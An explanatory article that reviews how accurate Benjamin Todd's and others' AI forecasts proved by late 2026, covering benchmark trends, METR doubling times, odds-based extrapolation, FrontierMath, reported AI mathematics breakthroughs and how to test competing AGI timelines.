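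Todd also ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, citing the AI Futures Project's August grading. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd's March 2025 article, which argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, drew complaints that he was repeating company hype. He now thinks it mainly erred by underestimating progress. He judged about three of its forecasts for the end of 2026 to be on track and three or four to be too slow. In his later panel forecasts, three results were within his range and two were far above it.

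He attributes much of this to averaging two trends. Capabilities had improved faster since early 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one.

METR's two doubling times give very different forecasts for December 2026. Over the 21 months from March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives three doublings, or eight times the starting time horizon, while a 3.5-month doubling time gives six, or 64 times. A forecaster halfway between expects 4.5 doublings, or about 23 times, little more than a third of the faster trend's result. That is a reasonable single guess for someone who can't choose between the trends, but it is unlikely to be right because neither trend leads there. A range covering both outcomes would have represented the uncertainty better.

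His other mistake was to treat every percentage point on a benchmark as equal. On many benchmarks, steady progress follows an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow by a constant factor over equal periods. Doubling the odds takes a score from 2% to about 4%, from 10% to about 18%, or from 50% to about 67%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects it to go from 10% to 12% in the same amount of time will therefore greatly underestimate progress.

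Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. On FrontierMath, correcting for S-shaped curves would still have left his forecast too low. The odds of solving a problem slightly more than doubled during 2025, as the best score rose from 24% to 40.7%. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the best score would have been about 55% in September 2026, but it was 94%. He would also have had to foresee an acceleration, which he admits he underrated.

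### Mathematics forecasts that 2026 has overtaken

The worst errors were about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an outstanding mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

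Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems. In January, Cotra had given only a 20% chance of a publishable result by the end of the year, and these results met that standard, at least for the mathematics itself. Todd had not expected a FrontierMath score in the nineties until about 2030.

Few people predicted the breakthrough. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy".

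Todd says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. Many people with long timelines relied on some version of that argument, which is now much weaker for mathematics. The proofs weaken arguments about other abilities less, because they don't show that a model can learn a job over several months or do the physical work that HLMI requires.

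### From short-term scores to AGI dates

The forecasts that can be checked so far are mostly about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics, where AI has improved quickly. Cautious forecasters have done well so far on broader economic effects. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and he reports none. His panel forecast that AI would help with 4% of work tasks, and the actual figure was 5.7%, which is a small miss in absolute terms.

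The five LEAP misses are also weaker evidence than five independent misses would be, because the faster trend continued, which could have caused all of them. If each forecast had an independent, even chance of being too high or too low, all five would be too low only about 3% of the time. The misses are good evidence that most people underestimated progress between 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that the same people will underestimate it over the next ten years.

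Todd's rule for company leaders, that an event may take up to three times as long as they predict, shows how quickly short-term accuracy becomes less useful over longer periods. Applied to Amodei's January 2025 forecast of two or three years, the rule gives a range of early 2027 to early 2034. Kokotajlo's, Lifland's and Hassabis's dates for AGI all fall inside that range, as does the latest Metaculus median, so the rule doesn't help readers choose between them.

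A better test would use questions on which people with short and long timelines disagree in advance. On the AI Digest's benchmark questions, the two groups gave different forecasts but were about equally accurate, so the results mostly failed to separate them. Cotra's wedding example is closer to what they disagree about, as is Dwarkesh Patel's even-odds bet on AI doing a small business's taxes by 2028, because nobody can grade that tax work quickly.
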